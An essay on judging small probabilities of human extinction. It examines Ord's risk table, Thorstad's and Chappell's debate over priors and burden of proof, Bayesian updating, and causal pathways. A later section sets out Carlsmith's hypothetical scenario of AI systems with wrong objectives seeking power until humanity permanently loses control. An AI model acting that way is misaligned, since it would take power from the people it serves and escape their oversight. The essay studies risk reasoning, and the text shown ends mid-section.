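# How much causal explanation a small probability of human extinction needs

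## What a small probability of extinction asserts

Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole often estimate the chance that an asteroid, a war or a new technology will end the human species, or permanently cripple it, within some period. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives an unusually full set of such estimates. Michael Aird's public database of risk estimates, compiled the same year, lists Ord's figures for the hundred years to 2120 as follows.

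| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Environmental damage apart from climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made dangers (nanotechnology and lasting dystopias among them) | 1 in 50 |
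| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence (roughly, AI whose aims conflict with those of people) | 1 in 10 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

The entries in Ord's table look alike but differ greatly in how well they are supported. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids that pass near Earth and can calculate their paths, whereas nobody can say what the unforeseen dangers are. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he had tried to keep his subjective estimates in the table, separate from the scientific figures in the rest of the book. A reader who accepts everything he writes about a danger may still arrive at a different number for it. Even the asteroid entry involves some judgement,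 since an impact rate alone can't be used to determine whether people would survive the impact.

The difference in backing matters most for the total, because the entries that scientists have measured best contribute almost nothing to it. The eleven separate entries add up to about 19 per cent, or about 18 per cent if the dangers are independent and humanity can succumb only once, which is close to Ord's 1 in 6. The four largest entries (AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made dangers) supply about 98 per cent of that sum. Asteroids contribute a ten-thousandth of one percentage point.

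### Credence

Each figure in the table is a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainty that something will not happen) to 1 (certainty that it will). Someone whose credence in a catastrophe is 1 in 30 considers it as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of thirty. Many familiar probabilities measure how often something happens over many cases, as when an insurer counts house fires. Human extinction can't be measured this way, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to record it. A credence is instead how strongly a person should expect the event, given their evidence. Two careful people with different evidence can therefore hold different credences without either being mistaken.

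Ord's estimate of 1 in a billion for exploding stars means he is almost certain that no such explosion will ruin humanity's prospects before 2120, and he needs grounds for that confidence just as he would for a high estimate. Verbal descriptions of risk tend to leave the strength of such claims unclear. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to call a risk serious and say no more, because readers could not tell whether he meant one in a million, which might still justify wearing a seat belt, or something far higher.

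In the caption to his table, Ord asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude of each estimate, and says the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower. For engineered pandemics, that gives a range from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even this surprisingly confident, and suspected that the order of magnitude itself may remain in doubt after years of research. Aird seems right about at least some of the entries. Ord applies the same factor of three to asteroids, which have been observed for decades, and to unforeseen dangers, for which there can be no observations, so the margin cannot reflect how much is known about each.

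### Outcome, period and assumptions

A probability has to be assigned to a specific claim. Nobody could agree or disagree with "There is a 1 in 1,000 chance from nuclear war", because the speaker has not said what would happen or by when.

Human extinction means that no humans remain, or too few to keep the species going. It is hard to bring about because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the very different environments in which people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Existential catastrophe is a wider category, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. The probability of extinction therefore can't exceed the probability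 of existential catastrophe, and it may be far smaller, since some existential catastrophes could leave billions of people alive. A global catastrophe can be less severe than either; ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposed threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. Good evidence that a danger could kill ten million people is therefore not good evidence that it could kill everyone.

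All of Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which is easily confused with extinction. In the interview, Robert Wiblin introduced the table as a list of chances of human extinction. Ord replied that his 1 in 6 was the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact, whether because of extinction or an irrevocable collapse.

Estimates of the risk from nuclear war show how much the distinction between extinction and the loss of human potential can matter. Ord got his 1 in 1,000 by multiplying a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century by a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end human potential. Aird's database also contains an estimate from Luke Oman, a co-author of a 2007 paper that modelled the climate after a nuclear war. Oman put the chance of a human population of zero, in the paper's scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot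 in the atmosphere, at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Aird reads that estimate as conditional on the scenario, though he is not certain. On his reading, Oman's figure is 200 to 2,000 times lower than Ord's 2 per cent. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Oman was asked only about extinction, while Ord was considering every way a war might destroy humanity's future. They may also have had different wars in mind.

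The period a probability covers can be just as misleading. If the chance of an event in any one year is *p*, and *p* stays constant, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In Aird's database, the philosopher John Leslie's 1996 estimate of extinction risk is about 30 per cent over the next five centuries, and Wells's 2009 estimate is 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year. At a constant rate, Wells's estimate comes to about 30 per cent per century and Leslie's to about 7, even though Wells's stated figure is much smaller.

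Ord counts a catastrophe as happening at the point of no return. For an asteroid, that would be the last moment when a deflection programme or a store of food could still have prevented the catastrophe, even if the impact came later. A catastrophe could therefore count as happening within his hundred years even if the deaths came after that period.

Estimators also differ in what they assume about human efforts to prevent the event. Ord's 1 in 6 allows for the chance that governments and others will recognize the dangers and act. His best guess was about 1 in 3 if humanity carries on mostly ignoring them, which he calls "business as usual". He preferred the lower figure as his main estimate, partly because business as usual is hard to define.

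An estimate also needs to define the cause it covers. Aird could not work out which dangers Ord's entry for unaligned AI includes. It might include only systems that pursue their own goals, or it might also include systems that obey a malicious owner or that upset the balance between nuclear powers as a side effect of doing their job. Aird warns users of his database that such uncertainty is common, and that most estimates under the same heading are not of exactly the same thing.

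A complete claim gives, roughly, a particular person's credence that a named cause will bring about a stated outcome within a stated period, on stated assumptions about what people do in the meantime. Many published estimates lack one or more of these parts. When two estimates differ by a factor of ten, it is worth checking that they refer to the same thing before looking for a disagreement about the world.

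### Five grades of backing

A claim can be complete in this sense and still come with no reason to believe it. A rough five-grade scale, which is not standard in the literature, helps to describe how much causal explanation supports a probability. Suppose the claim is that a road bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing within the next ten years.

- A *bare number* is a probability without any reason or method. A driver who uses the bridge says that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming down in the next ten years, and leaves it at that.

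- A *named hazard* adds a cause. The driver says that rust will do it.

- A *possible story* adds steps that contradict nothing known but have no evidence of their own. Salty water leaks through a joint in the road, rusts the steel girder underneath, and one winter a heavy lorry breaks it. Steel does rust and lorries are heavy, but the driver has never looked under the bridge.

- A *supported pathway* has separate evidence for each step. An inspector finds that the joint leaks, measures a girder that has lost a fifth of its thickness, learns from the drawings that nothing else could carry the load if that girder broke, and finds in the traffic records that lorries near the weight limit cross every day.

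- A *quantified model* puts measured or bounded probabilities on those steps. An engineer works out from the rate of rusting a 1 in 20 chance that the girder becomes dangerously thin within ten years. Inspection records give a 1 in 10 chance that, if it does, the inspectors miss it. Traffic data give a 1 in 5 chance that, if they miss it, a heavy enough lorry crosses before the next repair. The product is 1 in 1,000.

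The driver and the engineer give the same number, but only the engineer can say which step would have to be wrong for the probability to be 1 in 100. The driver's number could still be right. The grades describe the support a person can offer for a probability, and a lucky guess may be closer to the truth than a careful model with a mistake in it.

Real estimates do not always fit one step of the scale. Ord's estimate for nuclear war, 5 per cent times 2 per cent, looks like the engineer's calculation, but both factors are his own judgements, so their product is also a judgement and not the output of a quantified model. The breakdown is still useful, because a critic can accept one factor and dispute the other.

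Another mistake is to treat a pathway to extinction as supported when one of its steps is not, however good the evidence for the other steps. Much of the evidence about nuclear war concerns the early steps, such as the size of the arsenals and the spread of smoke. Nearly four years after his book came out, Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that, with the arsenals of the time, there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war to human extinction, and no solid story of how such a war could permanently end civilisation either. So on the scale above, the nuclear entry has good support for its first steps and at best a possible story for its last.

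A person can also know a danger well without having a method for putting a number on it. In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), estimated that the risk of failure at alignment lowers the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent. Aird records his comment on the figure: "I made up 10%, it’s kind of a random number." Christiano knew the subject as well as almost anyone and had views on how such a failure might happen, but he did not derive his number from them. Ord's figure for AI, 1 in 10, has slightly more structure, since he split it into a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The two figures also measure different things, since Christiano's is for lost value and Ord's is for the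 chance of a catastrophe.

A probability can have three kinds of support: causal explanation, base rates and expert opinion. A base rate is a record of how often events of a given kind have happened. Someone who has counted how often bridges of this age and design fall down can give a probability for the bridge without any idea of how it would fail. Someone who asks several bridge engineers for their judgement has expert opinion, which may draw on a good deal of knowledge that the engineers never spell out.

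Ord draws on both humanity's record of survival and other people's estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that presents a plausible pathway from a natural pandemic to human extinction, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics rests largely on the species having survived some 2,000 centuries of natural dangers. For his 50 per cent on AI, Ord notes that surveys of experts and of the public give about the same figure. Experts do not always agree, however. For engineered pandemics, ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Ord's 1 in 30 with other researchers' judgement of "extremely low".

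Which grade of explanation does a probability of a given size need, and how far can a base rate or an expert's word make up for a lower grade? Ord's treatment of nuclear war gives one answer. He counted the missing pathway to extinction among his reasons for not putting the risk higher, but not as a reason to put it at zero. That seems sensible, though it doesn't explain why the discount should stop at 1 in 1,000 and not at 1 in 100,000. Anyone who gives 1 in 10 for an event without precedent can expect to be asked how it would happen, but a very low number needs justification too. To give 1 in a billion, a person has to be confident that practically every way for the event to happen is closed, because a single overlooked way could make the figure wrong by a factor of thousands.

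## Possibility, prior plausibility and the burden of proof

Showing that human extinction is possible is not enough to show that its probability is about 1 in 100. People who give a probability of extinction with little explanation often defend it by pointing out that nobody can rule the event out. They are usually right that nobody can, since a volcano, a virus or an invention nobody has thought of yet could end humanity without breaking any known law of nature. But the specific probability still needs further support.

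### What possibility alone supports

*Regularity* is the principle that no contingent claim should get a credence of zero. A claim is contingent if it could be true and could be false, such as "An asteroid will end humanity before 2120." "Some bachelors are married" is not contingent, because it could not be true.

The main argument for regularity is that, under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, no evidence can raise a credence of 0. The rule multiplies the starting credence by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Someone with a credence of 0 in a fatal asteroid impact would have to keep it at 0 while watching the asteroid come down. In *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) gives the example of a person who starts with zero credence in the theory of relativity and so could never come to accept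 it, whatever the experiments showed. A second argument concerns betting. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* explains that, on the usual definitions of credence, a person with credence 0 in an event should accept a bet in which they lose something if the event happens and gain nothing if it doesn't, which looks foolish if the event is possible.

Philosophers disagree about whether regularity holds without exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin (its chance of landing heads), from 0 to 1. Her credence that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2, the length of the interval. Her credence that it is exactly 0.5 is 0, the length of a single point, even though the coin could be fair. Some defenders of regularity answer that her credence should be an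 infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but smaller than any positive real number. Alan Hájek doubts that answer, and in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) he argues against regularity as a requirement of rationality. The coin example depends on dividing credence among infinitely many possibilities. A claim such as "a pandemic will end humanity this century" doesn't raise that difficulty, so granting regularity does no harm here.

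Accepting regularity rules out only a credence of zero. A credence of 1 in 100 satisfies it, and so does a credence of 1 in 10^50 (a 1 followed by fifty zeros). Someone whose only ground for a number is that the event could happen therefore has no reason to prefer the first figure to the second. The driver who tells a possible story about the bridge without having looked under it is in much the same position.

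### The nontrivial probability gambit

The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objected to arguments that jump this gap. He was writing about *longtermists*, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Many of their arguments rely on the *time of perils* hypothesis, that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk stayed high, saving humanity from one catastrophe would only protect it until the next.

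Thorstad's argument has two premises. The first is that the hypothesis is implausible before anyone looks at the evidence for it, so a reasonable person starts with a low credence. The second is that its defenders have not offered enough evidence to raise that credence much. It follows that the credence should remain low.

A longtermist could contest either premise, by arguing that the hypothesis is plausible from the start or by producing better evidence. Thorstad complains that longtermists often do neither, and instead say that the hypothesis still deserves some "nontrivial" probability, such as 1 per cent, and that this suffices when the future is valuable enough. He calls this move a gambit.

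One of his examples comes from a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, the expected number is 10^48, so lowering the chance of extinction by 1 part in 10^20 would be worth 10^28 lives. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes the 1 in 10,000 figure and provides no support for it. If the right figure were 1 in 10^40, the same multiplication would give a hundred-millionth of one life.

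Thorstad also points out that almost anyone can invent more claims of this kind, which he calls the naming game. The best-known case is the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. According to the Wager, people should give some nonzero probability to a God who rewards faith infinitely, and should therefore try to believe. The objection is that other gods are possible, including one who sends believers to hell and sinners to heaven, and they deserve a nonzero probability by the same reasoning. Thorstad adds a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols without end. This would make the future extremely bad, and nobody can show that it is impossible. He thinks the right response is to argue that it is implausible, since inventing a cheerful scenario to balance it would only prolong the game. But the gambit was supposed to make it unnecessary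 to compare how plausible scenarios are.

His other argument starts from the fact that credences in mutually exclusive claims, no two of which can be true together, can't add up to more than 1. At most 100 such claims can each have a probability of 1 per cent, and at most 1,000 can each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. Since people can write far more than 1,000 mutually exclusive stories about the next million years, most of those stories must have very low probabilities. Thorstad concludes that the default probability for a strong claim about the distant future is trivial, and that anyone who wants a higher one has to argue for it.

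The limit is even tighter for existential catastrophes, because humanity can lose its future only once. If each catastrophe has a single cause, the probabilities of the separate dangers add up to the total risk. Ord's total of 1 in 6 leaves room for sixteen dangers at 1 per cent each. Someone who gives each of a hundred dangers a 1 per cent chance, because none can be ruled out, is committed to the view that an existential catastrophe is certain.

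This argument shows that most claims in a large set of incompatible claims must be improbable, but not which ones. One claim in a thousand might have a probability of 90 per cent, while the other 999 share the remaining 10 per cent. Thorstad still needs his first premise, that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible to begin with, to place it among the improbable claims.

He has better support for that premise in the number of things the hypothesis requires. The versions that give the future its highest value have four parts, all of which must be true: the risk is about 10 to 20 per cent this century, it drops within a few centuries, it drops by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and it then stays low without exception for a million or even a billion years. If each part has a probability of 1 in 2, given the ones before it, the whole has a probability of 1 in 16. If each has 1 in 10, the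 whole has 1 in 10,000. For the whole to have a probability of 1 in 10^15, a figure that Thorstad mentions without endorsing, each would need a probability of about 1 in 5,600. So a critic who argues that the probability is negligible can't just count the parts, but has to explain why at least some of them are very unlikely.

Each further use of the gambit also weakens the argument. Longtermists have used it for several empirical claims and for philosophical doubts, such as whether tiny chances of enormous outcomes should guide decisions at all. If an argument needs three independent claims and each gets 1 per cent, the probability that all three hold is 1 in a million. With a dozen it is 1 in 10^24. Thorstad allows that the longtermist argument may still work after one use of the gambit, depending on the numbers, but thinks it unlikely to work after a dozen. A story about extinction that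 needs several unexplained steps has the same problem, even if 1 per cent seems modest for any one of them.

### Chappell's reply

Thorstad's other example came from *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), a post the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell had published two months earlier. It argues that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in a model of the future with 10^11 more lives, and gives 1 per cent to a model with 10^16. The expected number of lives is about 10^14, and the model they are nearly sure of supplies only a thousandth of that. Showing that this model is very probably right therefore hardly changes the total. To bring it down, critics would need to show that the high-stakes model has a vanishingly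 small probability, or that an equally weighty bad scenario cancels it out. Chappell later told a commenter that the 1 per cent chance is only one consideration, which other scenarios could still outweigh.

Chappell applied this to an earlier paper in which Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive". In Chappell's view, neither description is enough to defeat the longtermist's calculation. A hypothesis with a probability of 40 per cent or 1 per cent is probably false, but either probability would be high enough for the calculation to hold.

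Chappell answered the gambit charge in comments under a copy of Thorstad's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. He said that Thorstad had misread him. His main aim had been to explain how expected value works, and the numbers were illustrations, sufficient for readers who already held roughly similar credences. He had not been trying to persuade anyone who thought the right probability was negligible. Nor did he think the many-gods objection caught him out, since his post had made an exception for scenarios that reverse the stakes, and he did not find the time of carols remotely as credible as the time of perils. A footnote in Chappell's original post bears him out on the main point. It allows people to give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think that is warranted, and he says he is inclined to dismiss "Pascalian muggers" in this way. (A Pascalian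 mugger is a stranger who promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet.)

Chappell also disputed Thorstad's view of who bears the burden of proof. He wrote that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible beforehand, and that he finds some possibilities quite credible that Thorstad appears to consider negligible. In Chappell's view, Thorstad therefore can't treat his own starting point as justified by default and everyone else's as unjustified until they have argued for it at length. Anyone on either side who wants to change another person's mind has to give that person a reason. Thorstad replied that he had deliberately left a number out of his paper because he had not given adequate grounds for one. He wrote "inconclusive" so that readers could decide for themselves how weak the arguments were.

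Chappell is right about expected value, and right that "inconclusive" doesn't mean "negligible". Thorstad seems to have attributed to him an argument for the 1 per cent that he never made. But if Chappell made no such argument, the 1 per cent is unsupported. His rule applies only to *credible* models, and high stakes are not evidence that a model is credible. His post doesn't help someone estimate how likely extinction is before deciding how much to do about it.

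### How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

In an earlier essay, *Epistemics (Part 6: Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence)*, Thorstad (2023) applied Carl Sagan's maxim to high estimates of existential risk. He argued that it isn't enough for such a claim to be physically possible, or for current evidence to fail to rule it out. The maxim is vague, but Bayes' rule can turn it into a calculation.

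A person's *prior* is their credence in a claim before they consider the evidence in question. The *likelihood ratio* is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

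To raise a prior of 1 in a million (odds of 1 to 999,999) to a credence of 1 in 100 (odds of 1 to 99), the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 10,000.

Suppose a warning sign always appears when a danger is real, and appears in 1 out of 100 cases when it isn't. The sign has a likelihood ratio of 100. It would raise a prior of 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000, a large increase that still leaves the danger very improbable. Reaching 1 in 100 would take a sign that gives a false alarm in only 1 out of 10,000 cases, or a second sign as good as the first and independent of it. Two newspaper reports that quote the same scientist are not independent signs.

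| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 1 in 100 | Independent pieces of evidence needed, if each has a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 10,000 | about 4 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 10 million | about 7 |
| 1 in 10^50 | about 10^48 | about 48 |

A large quantity of evidence can still have a low likelihood ratio. Thorstad's 2023 essay discusses the economist Robin Hanson, who noted that people had reported more than 100,000 UFO sightings since 1940 and that roughly 5 per cent were hard to explain. Hanson felt obliged to put substantial weight on secret devices, from Earth or beyond it, as the explanation for some of these. Thorstad objected that Hanson had dismissed the ordinary explanation, observer error, almost without argument. The objection matters because the likelihood ratio depends on how many puzzling reports there would be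 without such devices. Many people have looked at the sky over eighty years, and some of their honest mistakes were bound to be hard to explain afterwards. If those mistakes account for most of the puzzling reports, even thousands of such reports add little to the case for secret devices.

The maxim also doesn't define "extraordinary". Thorstad starts from claims that most observers regard as extraordinary. *Extraordinary claims*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, says that the number of people who believe a claim has no bearing on its prior. By its test, a claim is extraordinary if it contains precise details that nothing yet supports, or if it conflicts with deep generalisations about how causes work. Severe consequences and expensive remedies don't make a claim extraordinary.

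The article's main example is global warming, as someone might have judged it before seeing any temperature records. Carbon dioxide traps heat, so adding a lot of it to the air ought to warm the planet. The consequences are enormous, but the claim needs only ordinary evidence because it assumes the gas will behave as it always does. Arbital also separates doubts about a claim from doubts about the person who makes it. A stranger who offers to rent out a flat in New York may be running a fraud, which weakens their word as evidence, but owning a flat there is still an ordinary thing to do.

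Arbital's test seems the better one, at least for a prior. Under that test, the prior is lowered by unsupported details, such as a disease reaching every isolated island and killing almost everyone there, but not by how horrible extinction would be.

### Whether a very low number needs reasons

Bayes' rule doesn't determine which prior to start from. An old proposal, the principle of indifference, is to give equal credence to all possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. But as *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* notes, applying the principle requires choosing a privileged way of measuring the possibilities, and that choice can make an enormous difference.

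Someone who accepts that existential risk is high this century might think that, if people survive, the risk could then stay high, fall for good, or go up and down. If these three possibilities are equally likely, the probability that the risk falls for good is 1 in 3. If the same person instead treats each of the next 10,000 centuries as equally likely to be dangerous or safe, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are safe is 1 in 2^10,000, or roughly 1 in 10^3,010. Both calculations give equal probability to each possibility they list, but the results differ by about 3,000 orders of magnitude.

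Neither is a sensible prior. The second calculation assumes that the safety of one century has no bearing on the next, which is hard to believe when technology and institutions last from one century to another. People also have a lasting motive to reduce dangers to themselves, but no comparable motive to tie everyone up and play carols. That is a reason to think the time of carols is less likely than the time of perils, and it relies on knowledge of what causes people to act, which we can't get by counting possibilities.

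Thorstad's default of triviality is most convincing for a very specific story. A broad claim, such as "something will end humanity this century", has the combined probability of every specific story that would make it true, so its probability may be far from negligible even when each story's probability is negligible.

Pruss gives another reason to be cautious about very low priors. People can distinguish only a finite number of observations, and each one takes time. If the prior for relativity were low enough, no one could collect enough evidence to confirm it in a lifetime, or even before the heat death of the universe. Someone who thinks people should be able to confirm relativity by observation therefore can't give it a prior of, say, 10^−100. Such a prior satisfies regularity because it is above zero, but in practice it is almost as hard to change as a prior of zero.

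The chance that 332 fair coin tosses all land heads is about 10^−100. Thorstad says he probably wouldn't hesitate to put the probability of the time of carols below that. This is consistent with Pruss's reasoning, because Pruss doesn't think that people must be able to confirm every contingent claim. He makes an exception for the claim that there have been 10^10,000 fair, independent coin tosses and that all of them came up heads, because anyone can check the calculation that gives its tiny probability. Thorstad offers no such calculation for the carols, only the judgement that they are implausible and that nobody has produced evidence for them. That seems enough for a very low credence, but it would be hard to say why the credence should be below 10^−100 and not merely below 10^−20. Moderately low priors are compatible with Pruss's argument, since seven good pieces of evidence could raise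 even 1 in a billion to 1 in 100.

A very small probability isn't necessarily overconfident, either. In a comment on Chappell's post, Toby Crisford imagined one person with a credence of 10 per cent in the time of perils and another with 1 in 10^20. The second sounds wildly overconfident, but the first may also have to give a tiny probability of extinction in some distant century, assuming that humanity has survived until then, because she expects the later centuries to be very safe.

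Crisford withdrew this objection to Chappell after more thought. The risk could fall quite slowly, to 1 in *N* in the *N*th century. The chance of lasting at least *N* centuries would then shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, and since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the expected length of the future would have no limit either. The person with 10 per cent would only need to put the risk in the millionth century at 1 in 1,000,000. She would have good reason to, because lasting a million centuries is strong evidence that a species' typical risk per century is low.

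Anyone who gives a probability of human extinction has the burden of justifying its size. A criminal court acquits if the prosecution fails to prove its case, but there is no default probability to adopt when an estimate is unsupported. Rejecting 1 in 100 as unsupported does not establish 1 in a million or any other figure. A person who says 1 in 30 should be able to explain why the figure isn't 1 in 3,000. A critic who answers with 1 in a billion needs to explain why the probability is more than 30 million times lower than 1 in 30.

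The critic can also decline to give a number. *Bayesian Epistemology* describes versions of Bayesianism in which a rational person may lack a credence in some claims, or have an imprecise one. Chappell objects that refusing to assign probabilities in effect gives the possibility zero weight. His objection is fair if the critic then acts as though the danger did not exist. But a critic who says the evidence fits anything from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 has not given the danger zero weight, and may be describing the evidence more accurately than someone who picks a figure in between.

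## What a causal pathway adds to a claim of danger

Two people who put the chance of human extinction from the same danger at 1 in 30 and 1 in 3,000 have little to discuss if neither can explain how it would happen. A causal pathway, the sequence of steps by which a named cause would bring about the catastrophe, lets them take one step at a time, ask what would have to be true for it to happen, and look for evidence. Someone who doubts the engineer's figure for the road bridge, for example, can measure the girder.

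### One pathway and several

The probability of a pathway is the product of the probabilities of its steps, as long as each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The word "given" matters because the engineer needs to know how often inspectors miss a girder that has rusted dangerously thin, which may differ a lot from how often they overlook faults in general.

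A pathway's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. None of these can exceed 1, so the pathway can't be more probable than its least probable step. A sceptic may therefore need to examine only one step. If good evidence shows that this step has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance, given the steps before it, then the whole pathway has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance, however likely the other steps are.

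Most dangers have more than one pathway. The total risk is then at least as large as the most probable pathway and no larger than the sum of them all. If the pathways are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

which is very close to the sum when the probabilities are small. Suppose the bridge could also fall because a flood washes out its foundations (1 in 500) or because a ship hits a pier (1 in 2,000). Together with the 1 in 1,000 from rust, the total is about 1 in 290. The engineer's figure was a lower bound on the risk of collapse, because it covered only one way for the bridge to fall.

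Replacing the girder would bring the total down to 1 in 400. Someone who called the bridge dangerous because of rust would then be wrong about the rust, but the bridge would still be more dangerous than the engineer's figure suggested. Similarly, a critic who refutes one story about how a pandemic could end humanity lowers the estimated risk from pandemics only by that story's share.

Refuting a step that pathways share can remove more than one of them. Nearly every pathway to extinction has to end with the deaths of people on remote islands and in other isolated places. Strong evidence that small groups there could survive and rebuild would weaken most of the pathways at once.

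Multiplying the probabilities of a pathway's steps gives a reliable lower bound on the risk of extinction only when those probabilities have support. If they are guesses, the product is also a guess and could as easily be too high as too low.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies the conditional probabilities of six premises that together describe one way AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model fairly accurately what power over people would let them do. Such a system might seek power if it had the wrong objectives, because power helps with many different objectives.

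Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts), later asked them to assess the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives the results. The forecasters first answered alone and could then challenge one another on a shared platform. The table shows the medians of their final answers, from May 2023.

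| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Credence in the 2021 report | Product so far | Superforecasters' median | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
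| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The outcome is an existential catastrophe, not necessarily extinction.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number, and a reader can check those reasons against events. He gave a 20 per cent chance that the second premise was false, mostly because collections of specialised systems, with no overall plan, might do most of the useful work. He gave a 35 per cent chance that the fourth was false, because smaller failures might serve as warnings and because companies and governments have strong motives to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. If developers ignored a long run of smaller failures, a reader would have grounds for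 raising only the fourth premise's probability.

The numbers are still his own judgements. The 65 per cent for the first premise rests on forecasts of AI progress that the report does not discuss, and he asked readers to hold all the figures "very lightly". On the five-grade scale, the argument is better supported than a possible story, but it is not a quantified model, although it looks like one.

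Small changes to the probabilities of the premises have a large effect on their product. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the product from 5 per cent to 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to just under 2 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also noted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

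In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. He did not give new figures for the premises in that note, so readers could not tell whether he now expected AI sooner, thought it harder to control, or had changed his mind about something else. The later estimate is therefore explained less fully than the earlier one.

Carlsmith described the product as a lower bound, since AI could cause such a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. For instance, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. But he also suspected that pictures of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and that spending his time among people who worry about AI had biased his judgement, so his 5 per cent seems better understood as a best guess than as a lower bound.

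Comparing the superforecasters' estimates with Carlsmith's premise by premise shows where they disagreed, which comparing only their overall estimates would not. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42 per cent, and Carlsmith gave them 21 per cent. Assuming those three hold, he gave the last three about 25 per cent and they gave them 0.5 per cent. The widest gap was over the fifth premise, which he put at 40 per cent and they put at 5 per cent. So they largely agreed that people might build dangerous systems, but disagreed about whether humanity would recover from the first major failure.

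The disagreement over the sixth premise is of a different kind. Carlsmith regards this premise as substantially a question of ethics, because it concerns how bad a future controlled by AI systems would be. If the superforecasters had given it his 95 per cent instead of 40, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5 per cent.

The product of the forecasters' median probabilities for the six premises also doesn't match their answer when asked about all six together. That answer was 1 per cent, about five times the product. Part of the gap may arise because the median for each premise can come from a different forecaster, so the product may not match any one forecaster's view. People may also give lower probabilities when they judge a catastrophe in stages.

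### Uncertainty about each step

Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argued that estimates like these are far too high because they treat uncertain steps as single numbers. Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey used a modified version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed someone invents AGI (roughly, AI with abilities as general as a person's), dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI.

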